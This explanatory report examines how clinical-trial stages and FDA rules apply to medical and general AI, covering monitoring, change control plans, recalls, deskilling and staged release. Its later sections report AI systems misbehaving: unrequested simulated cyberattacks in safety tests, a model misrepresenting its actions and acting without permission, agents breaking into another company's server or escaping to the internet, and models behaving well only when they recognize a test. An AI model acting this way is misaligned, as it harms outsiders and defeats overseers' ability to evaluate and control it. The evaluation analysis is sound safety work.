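| Version, threshold and settings | At every change | A change that the supplier did not announce | Run stored test cases again |
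| Late, missing or rejected data | Daily | Twice the rate in the trial | Repair, then a silent run |
| Patients' ages and illnesses, and equipment | Monthly | A new group of patients or a new scanner | Accuracy test on local cases |
| Alerts that doctors open and follow | Monthly | Doctors open a third fewer than in the trial | Interviews and a small live study |
| Accuracy in a sample of patients | Quarterly | A result outside limits set in advance | Return to the last reliable version |
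| Serious harm | After every event | Any harm that the system may have caused | Pause the system and investigate |

Checking accuracy too often can mislead. If 30% of alerts were correct in the trial and a doctor reviews 100 alerts a month, chance alone will often move the monthly figure by up to 9 percentage points in either direction, so the hospital couldn't reliably detect a fall to 25%. The margin shrinks to about 5 points with quarterly checks of 300 alerts, and to less than 3 points with yearly checks of 1,200.

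Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If nothing is wrong, a monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate still has a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm in a year. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces this risk but delays the discovery of a real problem, so a hospital might react quickly to broken data connections and wait for more cases before deciding that accuracy has fallen.

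The sample should include patients without an alert, because reviewing only alerts can't reveal missed cases. The hospital also has to account for the system's effect on the record. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt treatment that researchers later count as evidence of sepsis. Running a silent copy of the version from the trial can help explain a drop in accuracy. If both versions become less accurate, the patients or data have probably changed, but if only the new one does, the update is the more likely cause.

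### When an update needs fresh evidence

Strictly speaking, a trial's results apply only to the version tested, but repeating the trial after every small correction would stop most useful updates. It is more practical to choose tests based on what the update could change. The team should retest accuracy if the update could change the system's output, and test it with users if it could change how people respond. A new randomized trial makes sense when these changes are large enough to put the original benefit in doubt.

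Suppose the invented kidney alert tool has done well in a trial. One model calculates a risk score from laboratory results, and a language model then writes the advice about drugs. Over the next two years, the hospital considers three updates.

The first is a lower alert threshold. Among 10,000 patients, 500 develop kidney failure. The old threshold catches 350 of them and produces 475 false alerts, while the new one would catch 400 and produce 950. The team can calculate this from stored scores because the model has not changed. But doctors would receive 64% more alerts, and the share of correct ones would fall from 42% to 30%. The old trial can't show whether doctors would still open the alerts. The hospital should therefore repeat the small live study, perhaps with some wards using each threshold.

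Next, the developer retrains the risk model on newer patients. The retrained model catches 365 of the 500 patients, up from 350. It catches 40 whom the old model missed, but misses 25 whom the old model caught. Doctors should review those 25 cases, since the patients may all have the same disease or come from the same ward. The team should repeat the tests on held-out and local data, then run both models silently on the same new patients. If the alerts go to similar patients at a similar rate, close monitoring can replace another live study.

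Replacing the language model is a bigger change, even if the screen looks the same. The new model may write more persuasively, omit different facts or recommend a drug more often. Doctors should grade its advice without knowing which model wrote it, and doctors should also try it on simulated cases, including some with wrong advice. The hospital would then need a silent run, followed by another small live study.

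| Update | Stored data | Simulated use | Silent run | Small live study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower alert threshold | Yes, using existing scores | No | Short run to count alerts | Yes | Only if doctors respond differently |
| Retrained risk model | Yes, including local cases | No | Yes, beside the old model | Only if the alerts differ noticeably | Only if different patients receive alerts |
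| New language model | Yes, with physicians grading the advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if advice or decisions change substantially |

Suppliers may also replace a language model without telling the hospital. The hospital could detect many such changes by running the same 200 stored cases every week, but it would first need to know how much the answers normally vary.

### Changes that FDA authorizes in advance

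In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to FDA if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. An exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission.

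FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA published a draft in 2023 and the final guidance in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025, on the 18th according to National Law Review, with the same three parts.

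Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a group within the population it already serves. Each change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA recommends that the changes be limited in number, specific, and testable by the manufacturer. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

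The protocol covers collecting new data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. It specifies what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or evidence of drift. Test data must be separate from training data and should generally come from other sites. The manufacturer sets the passing criteria in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not release the update.

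The FDA wants manufacturers to compare a new version with both the original and the most recent one. Comparison with the original exposes a gradual decline that checking only against the most recent version could miss. If each update were allowed to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without any of them failing the test.

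In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the tests will control those risks. For the kidney tool, the manufacturer should consider whether a lower threshold would distract doctors from other patients. FDA also expects the manufacturer to tell users about updates that affect them, for example through new instructions or a version history.

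FDA's guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once FDA has authorized it. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device under US law, and FDA can seize the product. FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates. CONSORT-AI, by contrast, leaves out systems that keep learning.

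FDA reasons that developers improve software repeatedly and that approving well-defined changes in advance is less burdensome than reviewing each one separately. This argument is good when the change is retraining, because the manufacturer can describe the data and the test beforehand. It is weaker when the change is replacing a language model with one that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can now list the new model's likely errors.

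Manufacturers also judge their own results under these plans. FDA doesn't intend to re-review the adequacy of changes made under an authorized plan, and the required tests can concern accuracy alone. A plan can therefore keep a device as accurate as it was at clearance without filling any gap in the evidence on whether it helps patients.

### Clearance without prospective trials

Most AI devices enter the US market through 510(k) clearance. According to epocrates, the manufacturer has to show that the new product is much like one already on sale, but not that it has a clinical benefit. The number of AI devices is growing, and Youn found 1,430 in the FDA's register on 1 March 2026.

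The newest count of supporting trials, by Abulibdeh and colleagues, linked 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. It covers authorizations up to 5 December 2025, as HealthDay (2026) reported. Some of the other devices may still have prospective evidence, because a prospective study need not be a registered trial. The earlier count found prospective studies for 53 of 691 devices (7.7%).

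Registered trials are rarest in radiology. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had one. That leaves 31 of 298 in the other specialties, or about one in ten. Radiology software often works on stored images, which makes it easy to test without live patients.

The reasoning behind 510(k) clearance is that a product closely resembling an established one needs less new evidence. FDA also tries to use the least burdensome approach that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For software that measures the size of an organ on a scan, a test on stored scans from several hospitals may well be enough. Requiring a large trial for every such product would delay useful tools and favour companies that can afford large trials.

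Critics reply that the older product may never have had a trial either, so a long series of similar devices can rest on very little clinical evidence. RAPS (2025) described a study of 903 devices by George Siontis and colleagues, who also warn that a device validated in one region may perform worse on patients in another. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told MedTech Dive that companies don't do clinical studies because the rules don't require them.

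The critics have the stronger argument when software influences diagnosis or treatment, because its benefit then depends on what doctors do with the output. AuntMinnie reports a proposal for prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance and multicentre trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. This would be a clear improvement, but 2,000 patients are still too few for many questions. If 2% of patients normally had a complication, a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm could reliably detect a benefit only if the system cut that rate to about 0.6%.

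Some decision-support software isn't subject to these rules. Broadly, the US legal definition of a device excludes software that gives recommendations to health professionals, doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion and now intends not to enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

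A tool that checks doctors' written notes and explains its suggestions could therefore reach US hospitals without clearance, depending on its design and marketing. Software that reads scans is still regulated as a device. Counts of cleared devices thus omit some of the language-model tools that hospitals use, and the hospital's own monitoring is especially important for those tools.

### What recall studies found

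Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these and delayed or lost functions for 44. A recall doesn't necessarily remove a product from hospitals, since the manufacturer may be able to correct the software in place.

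Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share in an earlier study of all devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. But a few devices had many recalls, and the risk for a single device was low. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

After adjusting for manufacturer type, specialty and clearance period, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For devices from publicly traded companies, the odds were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors' pressure for early launches may contribute. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more users could find a fault. The adjustment didn't include sales or use.

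Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorization. They also linked missing information about clinical studies to recalls, with a hazard ratio of 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). This result is in the same direction as the first study's but is compatible with no effect. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated hazard ratio of 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71). That estimate is also very uncertain, but it is a reason to take usability tests seriously.

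Neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run trials may also design and check their products more carefully. Recalls are also an incomplete measure of safety, because someone has to notice a fault first, and a gradual loss of accuracy at one hospital may never lead to a recall. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would let products reach patients early and give companies a strong reason to finish the studies, but the regulator would have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals depended on.

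### Whether doctors lose skill

Software can also affect how well doctors work without it. This matters when the system is unavailable or misses something that an attentive doctor would have caught. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced polyp detection software in late 2021. The comparison was possible because the centres used the software on some days and not on others.

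| Period and method | Examinations | Examinations with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction, without AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors had all performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced, while doctors were getting used to it.

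The main weakness is that the centres' intake of patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any change in how the doctors worked. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients in the main analysis had come for an examination.

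The detection rate with AI fits this explanation. Detection software should have raised the rate above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. A less risky mix of patients would lower detection both with and without AI, whereas a loss of skill would be expected to lower it mainly without AI. After the introduction, the rates with and without AI differed by 2.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The study also had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths, and no comparison centres without AI. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. However,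 these growths were too rare for a precise comparison.

Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognize an adenoma. They may have paid less attention because they had come to expect a marker on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest reduced motivation and focus as possible causes. Reminders or regular days without AI might reverse a lapse in attention, while a real loss of skill could require retraining.

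The study drew a good deal of comment, including a published reply under the same title from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that even highly skilled professionals might get worse as they come to depend on AI. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre read the paper as showing that AI still finds more cancers overall. The figures don't support that, since they mostly concern adenomas, and the detection rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced.

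Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some colonoscopy trials overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to the software had made doctors in the control arm less effective. That could happen where the same doctors worked in both arms, but it can't explain a benefit among doctors who had only just started using the software. Researchers could test the idea by measuring doctors' unaided detection before and after a trial.

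Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials. Starting the software at different times in different centres would also be a good design, because researchers could check whether detection was falling in centres that did not yet have it. Hospitals that already use the software could schedule occasional days without it and record how long each examination takes. Patients examined on those days might lose some benefit, so a hospital should schedule only as many such days as it needs to measure unaided detection.

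## Whether trial stages can be applied to general AI systems

Proposals to use trial stages outside medicine take two main forms. One is to keep the phases almost unchanged, which works best for software with one job. The other is to test a general model for capability and safety, then test each product built on it for its specific use. Several well-known researchers and executives also want an outside body to examine general models before release, and some compare this to the FDA's approval of drugs.

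### Cybersecurity tools tested like vaccines

In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021), Begoli, Bridges and colleagues proposed four phases for testing AI tools that defend computer networks. The team worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had tested such tools for the US Navy. In phase 1, experts examine a tool's design and run small tests. In phase 2, the tool is tested in a laboratory on malicious and harmless software, and against known ways of fooling AI. In phase 3, it runs in a realistic network against the mix of threats found in the real world. In phase 4, it is put into use and monitored, and can be recalled.

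The team had already done something like the first two phases. It interviewed a few dozen companies and found that salesmanship made their technology hard to judge, so it thought laboratory tests were necessary. One competition tested antivirus products against 100,000 files, and another involved hundreds of attack campaigns on a network with simulated users. The team had not yet completed a pilot in a real network.

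For that pilot, Begoli and colleagues suggested using honeypots in place of a placebo. A honeypot is a realistic computer without defences that researchers set up for attackers to find. Researchers would compare the honeypots with nearly identical computers protected by the new tool. This could show that the tool is better than nothing, but most buyers already have some protection and want to know whether the new tool is better than what they have. Attackers can also choose which computers to attack, so the protected ones may seem safer only because easier targets were beside them. A better test would randomly assign the new tool or the current one to different offices of a large organization.

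Begoli and colleagues describe the medical model as an inspiration rather than an exact solution. They concede that vetting cannot cover every possible attack, because nobody has a complete list of attacks. They also expect recalls to be difficult, since customers may be locked into contracts. Still, most of the medical scheme fits a program that detects malicious software, because the program has a stated use, a success rate and an obvious comparison.

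### Testing the model and the product separately

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it. GPT-4o is a model, while ChatGPT combines that model with a chat interface, web access and other components. A company may also build a customer service chatbot on someone else's model.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues apply this distinction to health care. They would first test the base model's general abilities and safety. They would then test each product for its own users and tasks, such as a clinician who wants a draft discharge summary or a member of the public who wants to know what a symptom means. The tests would cover intended use and foreseeable misuse. Shortly before full release, the developer may run the product silently, pilot it in a clinic or release it gradually.

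They recommend three methods throughout: multiple-choice questions, a second AI model that grades answers against written criteria, and review by human experts. The questions are cheap, but they may be in the tested model's training data. AI graders tend to give higher scores to long answers and to their own output. Human experts are the most realistic judges, but two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30 to 40% or more.

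Separating the model from the product helps mainly because the product can have a stated use. A tool for discharge summaries, for example, has known users and countable errors, so researchers can take it through the medical stages, as they did with AI Consult in Kenya.

A good result for the base model may not carry over to the product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that other companies can change a model's risks by training it further or embedding it in other software. Those companies may lack the expertise or the information about the model needed to repeat the developer's tests. Separating the base model from the product also does little for ChatGPT, which is a product without a single use.

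US regulators are considering a similar division. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device would first go through benchmarking, a set of non-clinical tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then provide clinical confirmation, ranging from a test on stored patient data or a silent run to a prospective study. Risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance.

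The FDA took the idea from the way doctors train and qualify, because nobody can test every question a user might type. The comparison is imperfect because medical examiners can assume that a candidate who knows the right treatment can also discuss symptoms with patients, or at least that supervisors will notice if they can't. In the British chatbot experiment, however, models that identified conditions well on their own were little help to the people using them. Clinical confirmation would therefore have to count for more than it does with a newly qualified doctor.

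### The dispute over approval before release

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, is probably the best-known advocate of drug-style approval for AI. In Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it*, he says companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. He compares current practice to thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, and says that releasing a product and suing afterwards is the wrong way to deal with such dangers. In Financial Express' *Same as pharma*, he says getting a drug approved takes about a billion dollars of work and calls this the least society should require for AI.

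Other advocates emphasize independence and incentives. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) notes that drug companies have to run clinical trials under FDA's framework, while AI companies test their models in private and employ most of the people able to evaluate them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a company has a strong motive to comply if it can't enter the market without approval, whereas a rich company can budget for fines. Experience with medical AI supports this argument, since device makers rarely run trials of patient outcomes and US rules generally don't require them to.

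Some industry leaders also want outside review. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Passing the review could later become compulsory. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block a model.

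A drug regulator can identify the product and the company, measure the risks, and see that development and testing are taking place. Carpenter and Ezell argue that several of these conditions don't yet hold for the most advanced AI, though they could in future. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation, likewise recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before applying it to such models.

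The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials could use vetting to punish companies they dislike, but in July 2026 it judged the existing American process worse than a formal one. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order that provided for up to 30 days of government access before release. Over the summer, an export control order led to a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's newest models, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for two weeks. A former White House staff member complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

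These critics are right about the American process. A trial stage is useful only if the people running it know what they are measuring and which result would let them continue. But this objection applies only to secret criteria, and De Mooy accepts review before release in principle.

A different problem for the advocates is that the FDA treats most medical AI much less strictly than it treats drugs. An agency that copied the FDA's current approach to medical AI would ask for far less evidence than Hinton wants.

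### A fixed version

Investigators in medical trials can usually freeze the system they are testing, though many don't report its version. A trial of a hosted general model can also use a fixed version, if the company behind the model agrees to freeze one and keep it available until the trial ends.

However, a general AI system has more to freeze during a trial. Mondaq notes that a device with generative AI can change through the underlying model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or its interface. For an agent, investigators should also record which tools it can use, what it may do without permission and what it remembers from earlier tasks. An assistant that can read email and one that can also send it may run on the same model but pose different risks.

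Carpenter and Ezell raise the related problem of combining evidence. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same molecule, but if two companies give the same model different instructions and tools, a report about one product may be of little use in judging the other. A regulator also has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The FDA's change control plans can handle routine updates, but only for a device with a stated intended use.

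Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model, so nobody can ensure that it stays unchanged. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore suggests offering hosted access first and publishing the weights only if the developer is confident that the systemic risk is minimal.

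### A stated use

A drug trial enrols people with a particular condition, but one person may use a general chatbot to write a complaint, check a contract and decide whether to see a doctor. Researchers could test each use separately, but they would soon need an impractical number of participants. If a chatbot has 200 common uses and each two-arm trial needs 1,600 people per arm to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, the programme needs 640,000 participants. Even if the chatbot had no effect on any of the 200 uses, about ten trials would find a significant difference by chance at the 5% level.

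Medicine also allows some uncertainty about use, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that its trials didn't cover. But if the drug can damage the liver, doctors know to watch for this whatever they prescribe it for. The harm from a language model's errors is less predictable, because an invented fact that does no harm in a short story could kill someone in a dose calculation.

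Developers can reduce the problem by running live trials of the most dangerous uses and relying on monitoring for the rest. They would have to look at how people actually use the product, because people can still ask for medical advice when a notice says the product isn't meant for it. Researchers can also define a use that the developer wants to prevent and ask, for example, whether a chatbot helps untrained people do hazardous laboratory work.

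### An outcome to count

Language models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, but those tests don't show whether a beginner can get useful help from a model or has the practical skill to carry out its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of this question, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet.

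Four participants with a language model (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five (6.6%) of those without one. The trial found no sign of a large effect, but it can't rule out a meaningful one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with a language model to 6 points higher, and the upper end would nearly double the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people per group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, so it is plausible that the models helped somewhat.

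The trial shows that researchers can study a dangerous capability with people, a control group and an outcome chosen in advance. That outcome was a safe substitute for the harm that worries policymakers, since a trial can't count real attacks. It is an imperfect guide to that harm, as process outcomes in medicine are to patients' health. A person who completes the tasks may still be far from causing harm, and someone who fails in a short study may succeed with more time.

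For other risks, researchers don't yet know what to count. Drug investigators check for liver damage because they have decades of experience with it. Carpenter and Ezell note that no comparable list of harms to check for exists for advanced AI, and that testers mostly look for failures that someone has already imagined. They add that banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

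Hinton's standard is also hard to apply. A regulator can weigh a cancer drug's side effects against extra months of life because both concern the same patients. To show that a chatbot does more good than harm overall, someone would have to weigh hours saved by programmers against money that fraudsters took from pensioners. It would be more practical to set separate limits for particular harms and require evidence of benefit only where a company claims a benefit.

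### A comparison group

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with METR randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

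The trial included only 16 programmers working on familiar projects, so it doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. But a survey of the same programmers would have wrongly indicated that AI sped them up.

METR then began a larger study with newer tools but struggled to maintain a comparison set of tasks done without AI. In February 2026 it reported results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable because some people declined to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

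Such choices probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a programmer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps half of those 40 tasks out of the study, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. Researchers can't correct for this unless they know about the missing tasks.

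Surgeons face the same problem with new operations. Researchers can start a trial while access is still limited and randomly choose who receives the system first. They can also compare a new model with the previous one, a comparison most users would accept. This can show whether an update is an improvement, but not whether people would be better off without either model.

### Exposure that grows in steps

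Developers can already do something similar to a small early trial by offering a model to a few selected customers and then gradually letting in more. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* explains that a developer that hosts the model can update or withdraw every copy if a problem appears. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought staged release could reveal problems early. They also warned that some risks appear only when there are many users or more varied ones, that attackers can wait for the full release, and that an uneventful first stage may give false assurance.

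When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited who could use the model and what they could do with it. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days. The public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would reserve the model's full abilities for a small group of testers. Restricting a capability seems more useful than staggering access over a few days, because such a short stage can reveal only frequent or obvious faults.

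Later that month, The Next Web reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't give the rate for the public product, which has the safeguards. The public learned of them more than three weeks after the release began, whereas a regulator would expect such results before deciding whether to approve a drug.

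OpenAI stopped before releasing its next model. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that in tests this model was more likely than earlier products to misrepresent its actions, and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Trial stages are meant to allow this kind of stop, but here the company itself decided which results were bad enough to justify one.

Holding back an AI system's release doesn't prevent all exposure to its risks. In 2026, agents working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike participants in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September another OpenAI model used a network error to gain limited access to the internet, and that the company paused some training.

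For an agent, the live stage begins as soon as it can reach anything outside the test environment, even if no one intended that. Developers should test the isolation itself before putting a capable agent inside. They also need to limit how staff use a new model within the company. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug that fails in development usually goes unused, while someone could steal or misuse an unreleased model.

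Some proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model in its own research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving the model access to research tools and training systems. He seems right, for much the same reason that a result from one hospital may not hold in another. A company would learn more by testing the model on copies of its internal systems, and then giving it access to the real ones in small steps.

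### How many clean uses would be enough

Even careful staging leaves rare harms undetected. As in a small live study, the upper bound on the true rate after *n* clean cases is about 3/*n*. That is the rate *p* at which *n* independent uses would have only a 5% chance of passing without harm:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 uses without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If 1.2 billion people then used the product once a week, that rate would mean 360,000 harmful events a week. The table shows how this upper bound changes with the number of harm-free uses.

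| Uses without harm | Highest rate not excluded | Harmful events per week at 1.2 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
| 24 million | 1 in 8 million | 150 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. How much they matter also depends on the type of harm, since a developer might accept 3,600 rude answers a week but not 3,600 that help someone make a weapon.

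A gradual release can do much better than a trial here, provided the developer notices the harm. If 1% of the 1.2 billion users receive the model for two weeks, they will use it 24 million times, far more than in any trial described in this field. But if the developer learns of only one event in 100, 24 million uses without a report provide no more evidence than 240,000 well-observed ones. Harm could still occur once in every 80,000 uses, or 15,000 times a week across all users.

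Uses also have to be independent. Suppose a team collects its 10,000 clean results by giving a model 100 prompts 100 times each. If the model tends to fail either almost always or almost never on a given prompt, the repetitions add little information. With a correlation of 0.5 within prompts, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 10,000 uses are then equivalent to about 198 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. Attackers make this problem worse because they search for prompts on which the model fails and share them.

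The bound does not apply to real use if a system behaves differently under test. Carpenter and Ezell cite the concern that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in actual use. Suppose a model never causes harm when it can recognize a test, but does so in one of every 1,000 real uses. It would pass 10,000 tests, or 10 million, and then cause 1.2 million harmful events a week. The formula limits only the rate of harm under test conditions, and no number of further tests of the same kind can confirm that the rate in real use is the same.

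An AI system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, a problem that drugs don't pose. Doctors in a trial may also behave differently when researchers are watching, and medical researchers can reduce this effect by relying on records that staff keep anyway. AI developers can similarly replay real requests, with users' consent, so that the system has fewer clues that it is being tested. This works less well for agents, because each action changes what happens next. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, but researchers have not established how reliable such methods are for large models. Developers still need to monitor a random sample of real uses after release.

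### Results in time to matter

By the time a study's results appear, many users will have moved on to another model. Hong and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026 and concerned models from mid-2025. METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, and its follow-up involved newer ones. The AI Consult trial in Kenya took more than a year to produce a published result.

The 30-day reviews under discussion in the United States would be too short for a trial that recruits patients or workers and follows them for months. Evaluators could use the 30 days for laboratory tests, attempts to break the safeguards, and a short comparison among a few customers.

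Medical researchers already run platform trials, in which they can add new treatments while the trial is under way. A similar trial of general AI could keep the same participating organizations, tasks and outcome measures, and add each new model when it becomes available. This would save the organizers months of preparation, though they would still have to persuade some participants to work with an older model or without AI.

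Some findings also remain valid after the tested model is replaced. For example, if people accept wrong advice because it is well written, a more fluent model may not solve the problem. Researchers could focus slow trials on how people use these systems, and use faster tests to check each version's accuracy and safety.

A regulator could instead allow a release on early evidence and require the rest afterwards. But a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that, five years after FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Permissions that expire unless companies supply confirming data, which Lee and colleagues proposed for medical devices, might work better. The shutdown of Anthropic's models showed that a company can withdraw hosted models quickly, though this disrupted the businesses that depend on them. A regulator cannot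 recall copies of a model once its weights are public.
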